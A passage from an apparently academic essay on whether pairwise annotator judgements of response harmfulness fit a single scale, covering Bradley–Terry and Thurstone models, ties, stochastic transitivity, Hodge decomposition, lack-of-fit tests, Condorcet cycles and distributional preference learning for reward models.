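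These adjustments cancel out on average when the predictions match how often each item wins. Suppose the model gives A a 75% chance against B, and A wins three comparisons out of four. Each win widens the gap between their scores in proportion to 0.25, and the loss narrows it in proportion to 0.75. Three times 0.25 is 0.75, so on average the scores stay where they are.

If A wins every time, no such balance exists. Each win widens the gap, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Tsukida and Gupta discuss remedies, such as adding a fraction of an imaginary contrary judgement. In practice, the gap also stays finite because developers stop training. But unanimity need not mean a large difference in harm. If two insults are identical except that one has an extra swear word, and every annotator notices it, the formula gives them as large a gap as it gives a refusal and a plan for a robbery. The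 gap measures how reliably annotators choose one response over the other, so it tracks the difference in harm only when annotators judge larger differences more reliably.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. Because the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore cannot determine whether the best answer to a request for help with a robbery deserves a higher score than the worst answer to a request for a cake recipe, although the network will score both. Some kinds of reinforcement learning avoid relying on score differences between prompts. In the group-based methods that Li and colleagues describe, the algorithm generates several responses to one prompt and subtracts their average score from each response's score, which also removes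 any constant they share.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, such as when an annotator answers "about the same". Developers often discard such pairs, as Bai and colleagues did with the weakest preferences. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two older models that allow for ties.

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold, α. A wins when the perceived difference in its favour exceeds α, so P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) − α). The probability that B wins has the same form with the scores exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The model is in effect a noisy version of Luce's semiorder.

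Roger Davidson objected in 1970 that a threshold breaks Luce's rule that the odds between two items equal the ratio of their strengths. He kept that rule and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. His formula is

P(A beats B) = π(A) / [π(A) + π(B) + 2ν√(π(A)π(B))]

where ν sets how common ties are. The term with the square root, divided by the same denominator, is the probability of a tie.

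Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally strong items tie half the time. With that setting, and strengths of 3 for A and 1 for B again, Rao and Kupper's model gives A a 50% chance of winning, B a 10% chance and a tie a 40% chance. Davidson's model gives 40%, 13% and 46%. Among the comparisons with a winner, A leads by 5 to 1 in Rao and Kupper's model and by 3 to 1 in Davidson's.

Both models treat a tie as a sign that the two scores are close, and training on a tie pulls them together. This is reasonable for two nearly identical refusals. But an annotator may also answer "about the same" because she can't weigh the insult against the hint. If the two are on a par, or there is no fact about which is worse, pulling the scores together would be a mistake.

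The experiments by Chen and colleagues don't address this problem, because the researchers chose ties that were close on a numerical scale. They trained language models for translation and summarisation with direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. Adding near-equal pairs labelled as wins made the results worse, but adding them as explicit ties, under either model, did not. For translation, they used as ties the two different versions of a sentence whose automatic quality scores were closest. For summarisation, they used the pair with the smallest gap in the scores of an already trained model.

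### When no set of scores fits

The models so far start with scores and derive choices from them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts with the comparisons instead. A dataset of winners and losers, however large, determines only a preference probability for each pair that someone compared. Scores may or may not be able to reproduce those probabilities.

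They answer that Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly if and only if we can give each response to a prompt one positive number so that the odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. We then say that the odds factor. In the example with A, B and C, the numbers 9, 3 and 1 give the odds of 3, 3 and 9. The scores are the logarithms of these numbers.

Training still produces scores when the odds don't factor. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimising the usual loss finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and weight each pair by how often it occurs in the data. So the scores depend partly on how often each pair is compared, even if the annotators' opinions stay the same. Suppose A beat C in 80% of comparisons instead of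 90%. If all three pairs were equally common, the closest model would predict 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 85% for A over C. If A and C were compared ten times as often as each other pair, it would predict 67%, 67% and 81%.

Fitting the model also discards some information about which response beat which. Hamilton and colleagues show that, once we know how often each pair was compared, the Bradley–Terry scores depend only on how many comparisons each response won. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each. Each response has one win, and would still have one if all three results were reversed, so the model gives all three the same score in both cases.

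Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on two artificial datasets, each with 16 items. The first followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, they altered the probabilities so that no scores could fit them, but kept the closest Bradley–Terry model the same as in the first. With about 131,000 comparisons, training recovered the target scores about equally well from both datasets. But the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first and 6.6 for the second, and more data could not remove the second error. In this test, someone who looked only at the learned scores could not have told which dataset was generated from a scale.

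A perfect fit would not show that the judges have a scale in mind. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the odds always factor if, for each prompt, the winners and losers come from two independent sources. Suppose a developer uses one model to write careful responses and another to write careless ones, and labels every careful response the winner. The careful model refuses 40% of the time and gives the hint 10% of the time, and the careless model does the reverse. When a refusal is paired with a hint, the refusal wins 16 times as often as it loses, since 0.4 × 0.4 is 16 times 0.1 × 0.1. The refusal's score is therefore ln 16, or about 2.77, above the hint's, even though nobody has compared the two responses or formed a view of how harmful they are.

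Hamilton and colleagues give another derivation of the Bradley–Terry model that doesn't assume anyone has a scale in their head. It finds the preference probabilities that are as close to even as possible, in the sense of maximum entropy, while still giving each response the number of wins it had. These probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the scores are by-products of the constraints on the wins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the model as a local approximation and denies that it makes human values "literally scalar or logistic". A reward model's scores are therefore not evidence that annotators judge harmfulness on a scale, because training would produce scores either way.

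## When can one scale reproduce the comparisons, and how is this tested?

To find out whether a single scale fits the comparisons, we have to check which of four conditions the preference probabilities meet. From weakest to strongest, the conditions are that the responses can be put in an order, that the probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, that they fit a latent scale with some link function, and that they fit a latent scale with the logistic link. Probabilities that meet one condition also meet all the weaker ones.

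In the example, annotators judge the insult, A, less harmful than the hint, B, in 75% of comparisons, and B less harmful than the plan, C, in 75%. What we can conclude depends on how often they judge A less harmful than C. We assume for now that we know all the probabilities exactly.

| A beats C | Is there an order? | Strong stochastic transitivity? | Does some link fit? | Does the logistic link fit? |
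|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 80% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 60% | yes | no | no | no |
| 40% | no | no | no | no |

### An order

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that this condition holds exactly when the items can be ranked, with ties allowed, so that no item loses more than half the time to one ranked below it.

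Suppose annotators usually prefer response A to B and B to C. If A also beats C 60% of the time, the ranking is A, B, C. Numbers that record this ranking form only an ordinal scale, so we can use them to tell which of two responses annotators usually prefer, but not how often they prefer it. If A beats C only 40% of the time, the preferences form a cycle, and every ranking puts some response above another that usually beats it.

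### Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as both A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C, which here means at least 75%. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak show that this is equivalent to a more intuitive condition. If A beats B at least half the time, A must do at least as well as B against every other item.

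At 60% the condition fails, because A usually beats B but does worse than B against C. Annotators might produce such a pattern if B and C are similar in kind, so that the difference between them is easy to see, while A and C are hard to weigh against each other. (There is also a moderate version, which requires A to beat C only as often as in the less lopsided pair. With two pairs at 75% this makes no difference. If they were at 90% and 60%, the moderate version would accept anything from 60% up for A against C, and the strong version would insist on 90%.)

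When strong stochastic transitivity holds, the numbers are still only ordinal, but their order also implies that replacing a response with a higher-ranked one never lowers the chance of winning against any opponent.

### A latent scale with some link

On a latent scale, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Because it is larger than either, any increasing link converts it to a probability above 75%. A result of 60% therefore rules out every increasing link, not just the logistic one.

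A result of 80% doesn't. The two 75% pairs must have equal gaps, so we can give A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0. The link then has to turn a gap of 1 into 75% and a gap of 2 into 80%. The logistic and normal curves can't do this, since they predict 90% and 91%, but a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens can. Davidson and Marschak show that with exactly three items, strong stochastic transitivity is all that a latent scale needs. (At exactly 75% the link would have to be flat between 1 and 2, which a strictly increasing function isn't.)

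Four or more items have to meet a further requirement, the quadruple condition. If W beats X at least as often as Y beats Z, then W must beat Y at least as often as X beats Z. The reason is simple algebra. On a latent scale, the first comparison means that

s(W) − s(X) ≥ s(Y) − s(Z)

and adding s(X) − s(Y) to both sides gives

s(W) − s(Y) ≥ s(X) − s(Z).

If Y and Z are the same item, the quadruple condition turns into strong stochastic transitivity in Davidson and Marschak's form.

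The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1958 that the quadruple condition guarantees a latent scale when the set of items is rich enough. Roughly, the preference probabilities must vary continuously, so that if one item beats A 60% of the time and another beats A 80% of the time, some item beats A exactly 70% of the time. We can then find a midpoint between A and C, an item that loses to A exactly as often as it beats C. Halving each interval again and again in the same way divides the scale into equal steps. These steps fix every score once we choose a zero and a unit, so the result is an interval scale.

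A few responses don't fix the scores nearly so well. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. If we put A at 10 and C at 0, we know only that B is closer to C than to A. B could be at 4, which makes the gap between A and B one and a half times the gap between B and C, or at 1, which makes it nine times as large. Both positions fit these percentages with a suitable link. So even when a latent scale fits a few responses perfectly, the comparisons may determine little more than which gaps are larger.

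In a finite set, the quadruple condition doesn't guarantee that a scale exists. Davidson and Marschak describe a complete check. We sort the pairs by the probability that the first item is chosen over the second, write an inequality between score gaps for each step in the list, and see whether any set of scores satisfies all the inequalities. A computer can do this routinely, but we need to know the order of the probabilities for all the pairs.

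Unanimous choices are a problem here, as they are for the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who always takes six cents over five, and always takes a fortune over nothing, would have to value both differences equally because both choices are equally certain. Davidson and Marschak call this "intuitively absurd". They therefore assume that no choice is ever certain, but much the same doubt could arise if the person made each choice 99% of the time.

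Economists have long argued about whether choices can reveal the sizes of the gaps between options or, as the orthodox ordinalist view holds, only their order. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) examine the philosopher Patrick Suppes's attempts to derive more than an order from choices, including from how often people make them, and cautiously defend the possibility of an interval scale based on choice. Even if they are right, the scale would be one of preference, and Michell could still ask whether harm itself has amounts.

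### The logistic link

The Bradley–Terry model fits all three pairs only if the odds, multiplied around the triangle, come to 1:

(odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C) × (odds of C over A) = 1

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 in each case. If A beats C 90% of the time, the odds of C beating A are 1/9, and the product of the three odds is 3 × 3 × 1/9 = 1. If A beats C 80% of the time, the product is 3 × 3 × 1/4 = 2.25. When annotators have compared every pair, the product is 1 for every triple of responses exactly when each response can be given a positive score so that the odds for any pair are the ratio of their scores.

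The scores then mean more than with an unknown link. A gap of 1.1 stands for odds of 3 to 1 anywhere on the scale, and three responses are enough to say that one step is twice another. But this precision comes from assuming the logistic curve. Data from Thurstone's model also fail the condition, since the normal link predicts 91.1% and a product of about 0.88. A product other than 1 is therefore weak evidence against a latent scale, although it rules out a Bradley–Terry scale if we know the probabilities exactly.

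### Four cars and no scale

With three items, any set of preference probabilities that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity by some margin has a latent scale. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that for any number of items from four upwards, some sets of probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but are far from every latent-scale model, whatever its link and scores. They measure the distance as the squared error in the preference probabilities, averaged over all pairs, and this average stays above a fixed positive number however many items there are. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this error, because it comes from the model.

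Their example is about choosing cars. Cars 1, 2, 3 and 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and are also in that order for comfort. If one car goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre than the other, the buyer always takes it. Otherwise she chooses by comfort, with some noise. Her choices include these:

| Pair | Difference in fuel economy | What decides | How often the first car wins |
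|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 2 km | comfort | 6/8 |
| 3 against 4 | 6 km | comfort | 5/8 |
| 1 against 3 | 8 km | comfort | 7/8 |
| 2 against 4 | 12 km | fuel | 8/8 |

Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4. The quadruple condition then requires car 1 to beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 only 7/8 of the time, while car 2 always beats car 4, so no combination of scores and link can reproduce these results. The condition would still fail if car 2 beat car 4 95% of the time.

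The buyer never contradicts the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, and any three of the cars satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so a check on triples alone would have missed the problem. Davidson and Marschak's own experiment, which used bets, tested triples. Passing such a test only partly supports a latent scale, though failing it rules one out. No single scale fits the buyer's choices because she uses two criteria and switches between them according to the size of the difference. An annotator who goes by danger when two responses differ greatly in danger, and by rudeness when they don't, would judge in the same way, and this seems a sensible way to judge harmfulness.

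Some experimental evidence suggests that real choices often behave like this. Shah and colleagues cite several studies in which latent-scale models fitted badly. In one of them, *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) tested restrictions on how people's choices between gambles vary. Shah and colleagues quote them as saying that their data "soundly rejected" all the parametric curves they tried, while strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". That puts the subjects' choices at least on the second step of the ladder, but not at the top. They could still be above the second step, because a link that wasn't tested might have fitted. A gamble also has stated prizes and chances, so the result may not carry over to a quality as vague as harmfulness.

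### Splitting the comparisons into scores and cycles

Knowing how badly a latent scale fits is often more useful than knowing only whether it fits. The Hodge decomposition measures this by splitting a set of comparisons into a part that comes from differences in scores and a cyclic part, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced this method to the analysis of rankings.

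In the case where A beats C 40% of the time, the log-odds (the natural logarithms of the odds) are 1.10 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and −0.41 for A over C. When every pair is included and weighted equally, a response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting itself as 0. A scores (0 + 1.10 − 0.41)/3, or 0.23, B scores 0 and C scores −0.23. These scores generalise the Borda count, which averages the probabilities of winning.

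We find the cyclic part by adding the log-odds around the triangle (A over B, B over C and C over A). The total is 1.10 + 1.10 + 0.41 = 2.60, which is 0.87 for each pair when divided equally. The scores and the cyclic part add up to the original log-odds. For A over B, the sum is 0.23 from the scores plus 0.87 from the cycle, or 1.10. For C over A, it is −0.46 plus 0.87, or 0.41.

The scores therefore rank A above C, and on their own they predict that A will beat C 61% of the time, but C actually beats A 60% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, and A scores higher because the average includes results against B, where A does better than C.

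The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the total, and we can calculate the cyclic part's share of it.

| A beats C | Product of odds | Scores of A, B and C | Cyclic part of each pair | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.10, 0, −1.10 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 2.25 | 0.83, 0, −0.83 | 0.27 | 5% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 0.60 | 42% |
| 40% | 13.5 | 0.23, 0, −0.23 | 0.87 | 88% |

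The name "cyclic" is slightly misleading, because the size of the cyclic part measures the distance from a Bradley–Terry scale. At 80% there is a cyclic part even though nobody's preferences form a cycle and a latent scale with a different link fits perfectly. At 60% the cyclic part is large and there is still no cycle. A cycle appears only when the cyclic part is big enough to overturn a difference in scores.

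If annotators have not compared every pair, there can be a third part, called harmonic. For example, four responses might form a ring in which each beats the next 75% of the time and nobody has compared opposite responses. No three responses have all been compared with one another, so there are no inconsistent triangles, but no set of scores can place each response above the next all the way round.

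A reward model trained in the usual way doesn't necessarily find the scores in the table. Okahara and colleagues warn that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to win-or-lose data from intransitive preferences need not recover the score part. In the 40% case, the difference is small if annotators compare all pairs equally often, since the fitted scores are 0.20, 0 and −0.20. But if they compare A with C ten times as often as each other pair, the fitted scores become −0.14 for A, 0 for B and 0.14 for C, which reverses the ranking. This happens once they compare A with C more than two and a half times as often as each other pair. When preferences form a cycle, the choice of pairs can therefore determine which response is ranked least harmful.

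### Testing with limited data

When the number of judgements is limited, chance will produce some odd results even if a scale fits perfectly. Suppose A, B and C lie on such a scale, and A beats C 90% of the time. If annotators judge each pair once, there is an 11% chance that the three judgements form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A test has to distinguish these chance results from real failures of the scale.

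The classical test, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940, counts the triples in which the majorities form a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, propose a test that uses more of the information. They start from graded outcomes, such as the winning margin in a basketball game. They find the scores whose differences come closest to the average outcome of each pair, then add up the squared errors, weighting each by the number of times that pair was compared. If the total is larger than noise would plausibly produce, a latent scale doesn't fit.

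In one simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons of each pair, Singh and Davidov added cyclic preferences to two triples. Their test detected the lack of fit in 82% of the simulated datasets, while the classical test detected it in 8%. They also tested nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected a latent scale of team strength in every one, though only narrowly in 2023–24. The teams involved in cycles changed a good deal from season to season. They caution that lack of fit makes a cycle likely but doesn't prove one exists.

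Basketball is close to an ideal case because there are only 30 teams and they play each other repeatedly. The test can detect a misfit only if the comparisons include a triangle whose results don't add up. If the network of comparisons has no loops, some set of scores reproduces the averages exactly, and the test statistic is zero whatever the truth is. For example, if the only comparisons are A with B and B with C, there is no direct comparison of A with C to check against the sum of the two gaps.

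Language-model data are usually less suited to this test. In the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected, each choice was between two new responses. Because no response appears in more than one pair, a scale can reproduce any preference probability by adjusting the gap between the two scores. Such data can't reveal a failure of transitivity, however many pairs there are. A reward model links the pairs, because one network scores all the responses. If it predicts new judgements badly, the judgements may not fit a single scale, but the network may equally have failed to pick up the relevant features of the text.

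Suppose instead that a developer does collect triangles, but with only one judgement per pair. Singh and Davidov show that their method then can't separate noise from cyclic preferences unless we already know either the level of noise or which few items are suspect, so that the rest can serve as a baseline. They simulated networks of 30 to 200 items with six known suspects. The test detected the misfit in 42% to 55% of cases when half of all the pairs had one comparison and the rest had none, and in 31% to 43% when only a third of the pairs had one. A third of all pairs is still far more than anyone collects for a reward model, and in practice the developer has no list of suspects. Singh and Davidov acknowledge that finding the suspects may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

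Annotators' choices are also wins and losses, not graded margins. Singh and Davidov give a version of their statistic for the Bradley–Terry model and report that it works in preliminary experiments, but they don't consider it fully satisfactory and leave finding a better one as an open problem. Okahara and colleagues work with wins and losses directly. Their model estimates the score part and the cyclic part together and gives the probability that the data meet each kind of stochastic transitivity. It assumes that most of the cyclic part is small unless there is evidence otherwise. This is reasonable, but with very few judgements per pair the result would depend heavily on that assumption.

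A cruder check is possible for wins and losses. If strong stochastic transitivity holds and the judgements are independent, three single judgements form a cycle at most 25% of the time, with the maximum reached when the three responses are equally harmful. A developer with three responses to each of many prompts, and one judgement of every pair, could count the cycles. A rate clearly above 25% would rule out a latent scale for at least some prompts. A lower rate would show very little. The 80% case in the example produces cycles 16% of the time and the 40% case 36% of the time, so a few prompts of the second kind among many ordinary ones would not raise the overall rate above 25%.

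Learning about a particular prompt requires repeated judgements of the same pairs. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time, it takes about 100 judgements of each pair before the sum of the log-odds around the triangle differs from zero by two standard errors. If A instead beats C only 40% of the time, about ten judgements of each pair are enough to cast doubt on the Bradley–Terry model. But it still takes about 100 judgements of A against C to establish that C usually wins and that there is therefore a cycle.

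## Can disagreement between judges rule out a single scale?

Comparisons pooled from many annotators may fit no single scale, even if each annotator's own comparisons fit one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard account, in which a reward function can represent one person's preferences if they are complete and transitive. But a reward model learns from many people, and majority preferences can be intransitive even when each person's are transitive.

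### Three annotators and a cycle

Suppose that, besides the insult and the hint about cash, a third response tells the would-be robber, falsely, that the bank is about to fail. If he passes this rumour on, thousands of customers may queue for nothing. Three annotators rank the responses, each with a different priority:

| Annotator's priority | Most harmful | Second | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
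| Severity | hint | insult | rumour |
| Likelihood | insult | rumour | hint |
| Reach | rumour | hint | insult |

All three rankings are reasonable. The rumour is the least severe because at worst it wastes an afternoon, but it is more likely to do harm than the hint and could affect far more people than either of the other responses.

Two of the three annotators judge the hint more harmful than the insult, two judge the insult more harmful than the rumour, and two judge the rumour more harmful than the hint. These majority judgements form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the pattern in the 1780s.

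Each annotator could have an interval scale of harm, or even one with a meaningful zero, and the majority preferences would still form a cycle. So a cycle in pooled data is no evidence that any individual lacks a scale. But no single set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and Bradley–Terry training would predict an even split on every pair, although two-thirds of the annotators agree on each.

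A single annotator who picks whichever item is better on most of her criteria would produce the same cycle every time. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, study a noisy version of this rule, in which each item has a score on each attribute and the item ahead on most attributes wins. They show that with three attributes the cycles can be arbitrarily strong. When three annotators each use one criterion, only 67% of their judgements follow the cycle, whereas one annotator who counts criteria can follow it 100% of the time.

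### How much can disagreement explain?

From here on, let A, B and C be any three responses. Suppose each annotator has a ranking of them and the same mix of annotators judges every pair. Give an annotator one point if she ranks A above B and one point if she ranks B above C, and take a point away if she ranks A above C. If she earns both points, she must rank A above C, so her total is 1. If she earns only one of them, her total is 0 or 1. If she earns neither, she ranks C above B and B above A, so her total is 0. Nobody can exceed 1, and therefore the average can't either:

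P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

This is the triangle condition. If the first two probabilities are 75%, A must beat C at least half the time.

A group of consistent annotators can therefore produce a result of 60% for A against C, even though that result rules out every latent scale for the pooled choices. For example, 50% could rank the responses A, B, C, 25% B, C, A, 15% C, A, B, and 10% A, C, B. They can't produce a result of 40%, because the left-hand side would then be 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. Condorcet's cycle gives exactly 1, so disagreement between consistent annotators can't produce a cycle of three in which every majority is larger than two-thirds.

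This changes little when annotators waver. If someone's choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, they also meet the triangle condition, and so does any average over such people. A result of 40% therefore implies that at least one annotator violates strong stochastic transitivity, provided that the same mix of people judged every pair. The mix can easily differ between pairs. If people who care about severity judge one pair and people who care about likelihood judge another, the pooled percentages can form any pattern. A developer can avoid this by asking each annotator about all three pairs.

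### What training on pooled choices ranks first

When no scale fits the pooled choices, training still produces scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with "hidden context", Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a response's average probability of beating the others. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions she followed.

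At the best fit, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If A has a higher score than B, the model predicts that A will beat B more often than not and will do better than B against every other response. A therefore has more predicted wins than B, so it must have more actual wins too.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a score for each response that training can set freely. Real datasets meet none of these assumptions. If annotators compare some pairs more often than others, for example, the order can change.

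The Borda count can differ from the order of average utility, where utility means how good a response is for a particular person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with these numbers:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

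Everyone who values B at only 1 values A at 0, and each person chooses the response she values more. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B loses to A but beats C 90% of the time, which gives it the highest Borda count. The trained scores therefore put B first and imply that it will beat A in 54% of comparisons, when it wins only 40%. B ranks first because it beats C so often, though usually by a small margin, since most people value B at 3 and C at 2. If C were not in the dataset, training would put A first.

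Average utility isn't obviously the better guide. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme utilities, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In any case, no training method can recover the average from comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, its average is 1, which is higher than A's. If B is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, its average is −1, which is lower. The comparison data are identical in both cases, because the first half always prefers B and the second half always prefers A.

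The two orders agree if, roughly, people's departures from a response's average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. This fairly strict condition resembles Thurstone's assumption of equal spread, and it fails when one response divides people more than the others do.

Training by Borda count can also reward annotators who misreport their preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two annotators rank three responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, and there is no cycle. But A's Borda count is 70% and C's is 60%, so training prefers A. If the three annotators who prefer C falsely rank A last, A's count falls to 40% and C comes first.

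### A range of scores for each response

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the network gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

This is Thurstone's model with unequal spreads and uncorrelated impressions. In the other version, the network spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. A wide range suggests that judges would disagree about the response.

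They tested both versions on a mixture of Bai and colleagues' comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. It was largely possible to tell from the prompt which of the two the annotators had judged. To obscure this, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the other criterion. They then trained reward models on the mixture and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe.

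An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of the pairs. The distributional models did worse when the researchers compared mean scores, at 30.5% and 32.1%. But when they compared pessimistic scores, which a response should exceed 99% of the time, the rates fell to 20.3% for the normal version and 13.4% for the ten-score version. With pessimistic scores, the distributional models picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts about 66% of the time, against 68% for the ordinary model.

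That is a real improvement, although a reward model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful response in just 3.7% of pairs. That model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers also created much of the hidden context themselves and tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

Both versions treat the scores of A and B as independent draws, even though the same annotator judges both responses. If half the annotators go by severity and half by likelihood, the model can learn that the scores of the hint and the insult both vary, but it cannot represent that the annotators who think worse of one think better of the other.

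The ten-score version can still represent cycles, as a set of dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron illustrates. Makhijani and Ugander list their faces:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

Four dice can be numbered so that A rolls higher than B two-thirds of the time, and so does B against C, C against D, and D against A. Every roll is a number on one scale, but assigning each die a single fixed number can't reproduce these results. A judge whose impressions fluctuated like the dice would have a scale at every moment and still produce a cycle. For this to happen, the impressions must fluctuate differently for different items. Makhijani and Ugander prove that there are no cycles if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. The version of distributional preference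 learning that uses normal distributions can't produce cycles either, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

### Are cycles inevitable?

Liu and colleagues argue that Condorcet cycles are almost certain to occur once there are enough possible responses to a prompt. They ask only for an order, in which whichever of two responses the majority prefers has the higher score, so without ties nothing but a Condorcet cycle can rule out a reward model. (The paper also has results on Nash equilibria, which concern training without scores.)

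In their model, every response has a positive weight. An annotator picks her first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks her second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues until she has ranked them all. At least three annotators do this independently. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. For a fixed number of annotators, and weights within fixed limits, Liu and colleagues prove that

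P(the majorities contain a cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

With three equally weighted annotators, for example, any given three responses have only a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. But 300 responses divide into 100 separate triples, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%.

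Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because its cycles arise from the small size of the panel. In their model, the probability that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population from which the annotators come fits a latent scale perfectly. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, a panel of three produces a cycle in about 0.8% of cases, and cycles become rarer as the panel grows. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to demand scores that match every majority of a small panel, but it gives no reason to think that the wider population lacks a scale.

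Liu and colleagues also don't show that real annotators behave like the model, since they don't fit it to anyone's rankings. They accept that treating all rankings as equally likely can be unrealistic, and that annotators typically rank only a few responses. The limits on the weights are also a strong assumption, because they give every response some minimum chance of beating any other. Annotators might unanimously judge a refusal less harmful than a complete plan for a robbery, and such agreement would make cycles less common than the theorem suggests.

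Cycles could also be a bigger problem with real annotators than in the model. If a third of the population goes by severity, a third by likelihood and a third by reach, the cycle remains however many people judge. To get some idea of how often a whole population might have a cycle, Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also cite a cycle found in a large electorate. Neither shows how common such cycles are in judgements of harm, because that depends on how people's priorities are distributed.

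### When a reward model can tell more responses apart

The disagreement a reward model must handle also depends on which responses it can distinguish. Before scoring a response, the network turns the text into a representation, a list of numbers describing its features. Two responses with the same representation get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines what happens when this representation becomes more detailed.

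A reward model's excess loss is how much higher its average loss is than that of a model that predicts every preference probability correctly. They prove that this excess divides exactly into two parts, the embedding loss and the agreement cost. The embedding loss is the loss added by treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost is the misfit that remains between the scores and the preference probabilities after those probabilities are averaged over responses that the network treats as the same.

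The hint, the insult and the rumour illustrate the division. Suppose the representation records only whether a response makes a claim about the bank, so that the hint and the rumour look identical. Two-thirds of annotators judge the hint more harmful than the insult, and one-third judge the rumour more harmful than the insult. The average is an even split, which equal scores fit perfectly, so all the excess loss, about 0.057 per comparison, is embedding loss. Adding a feature that distinguishes the hint from the rumour removes the embedding loss, but the network must now fit the full cycle. The best scores are still equal, and the same 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

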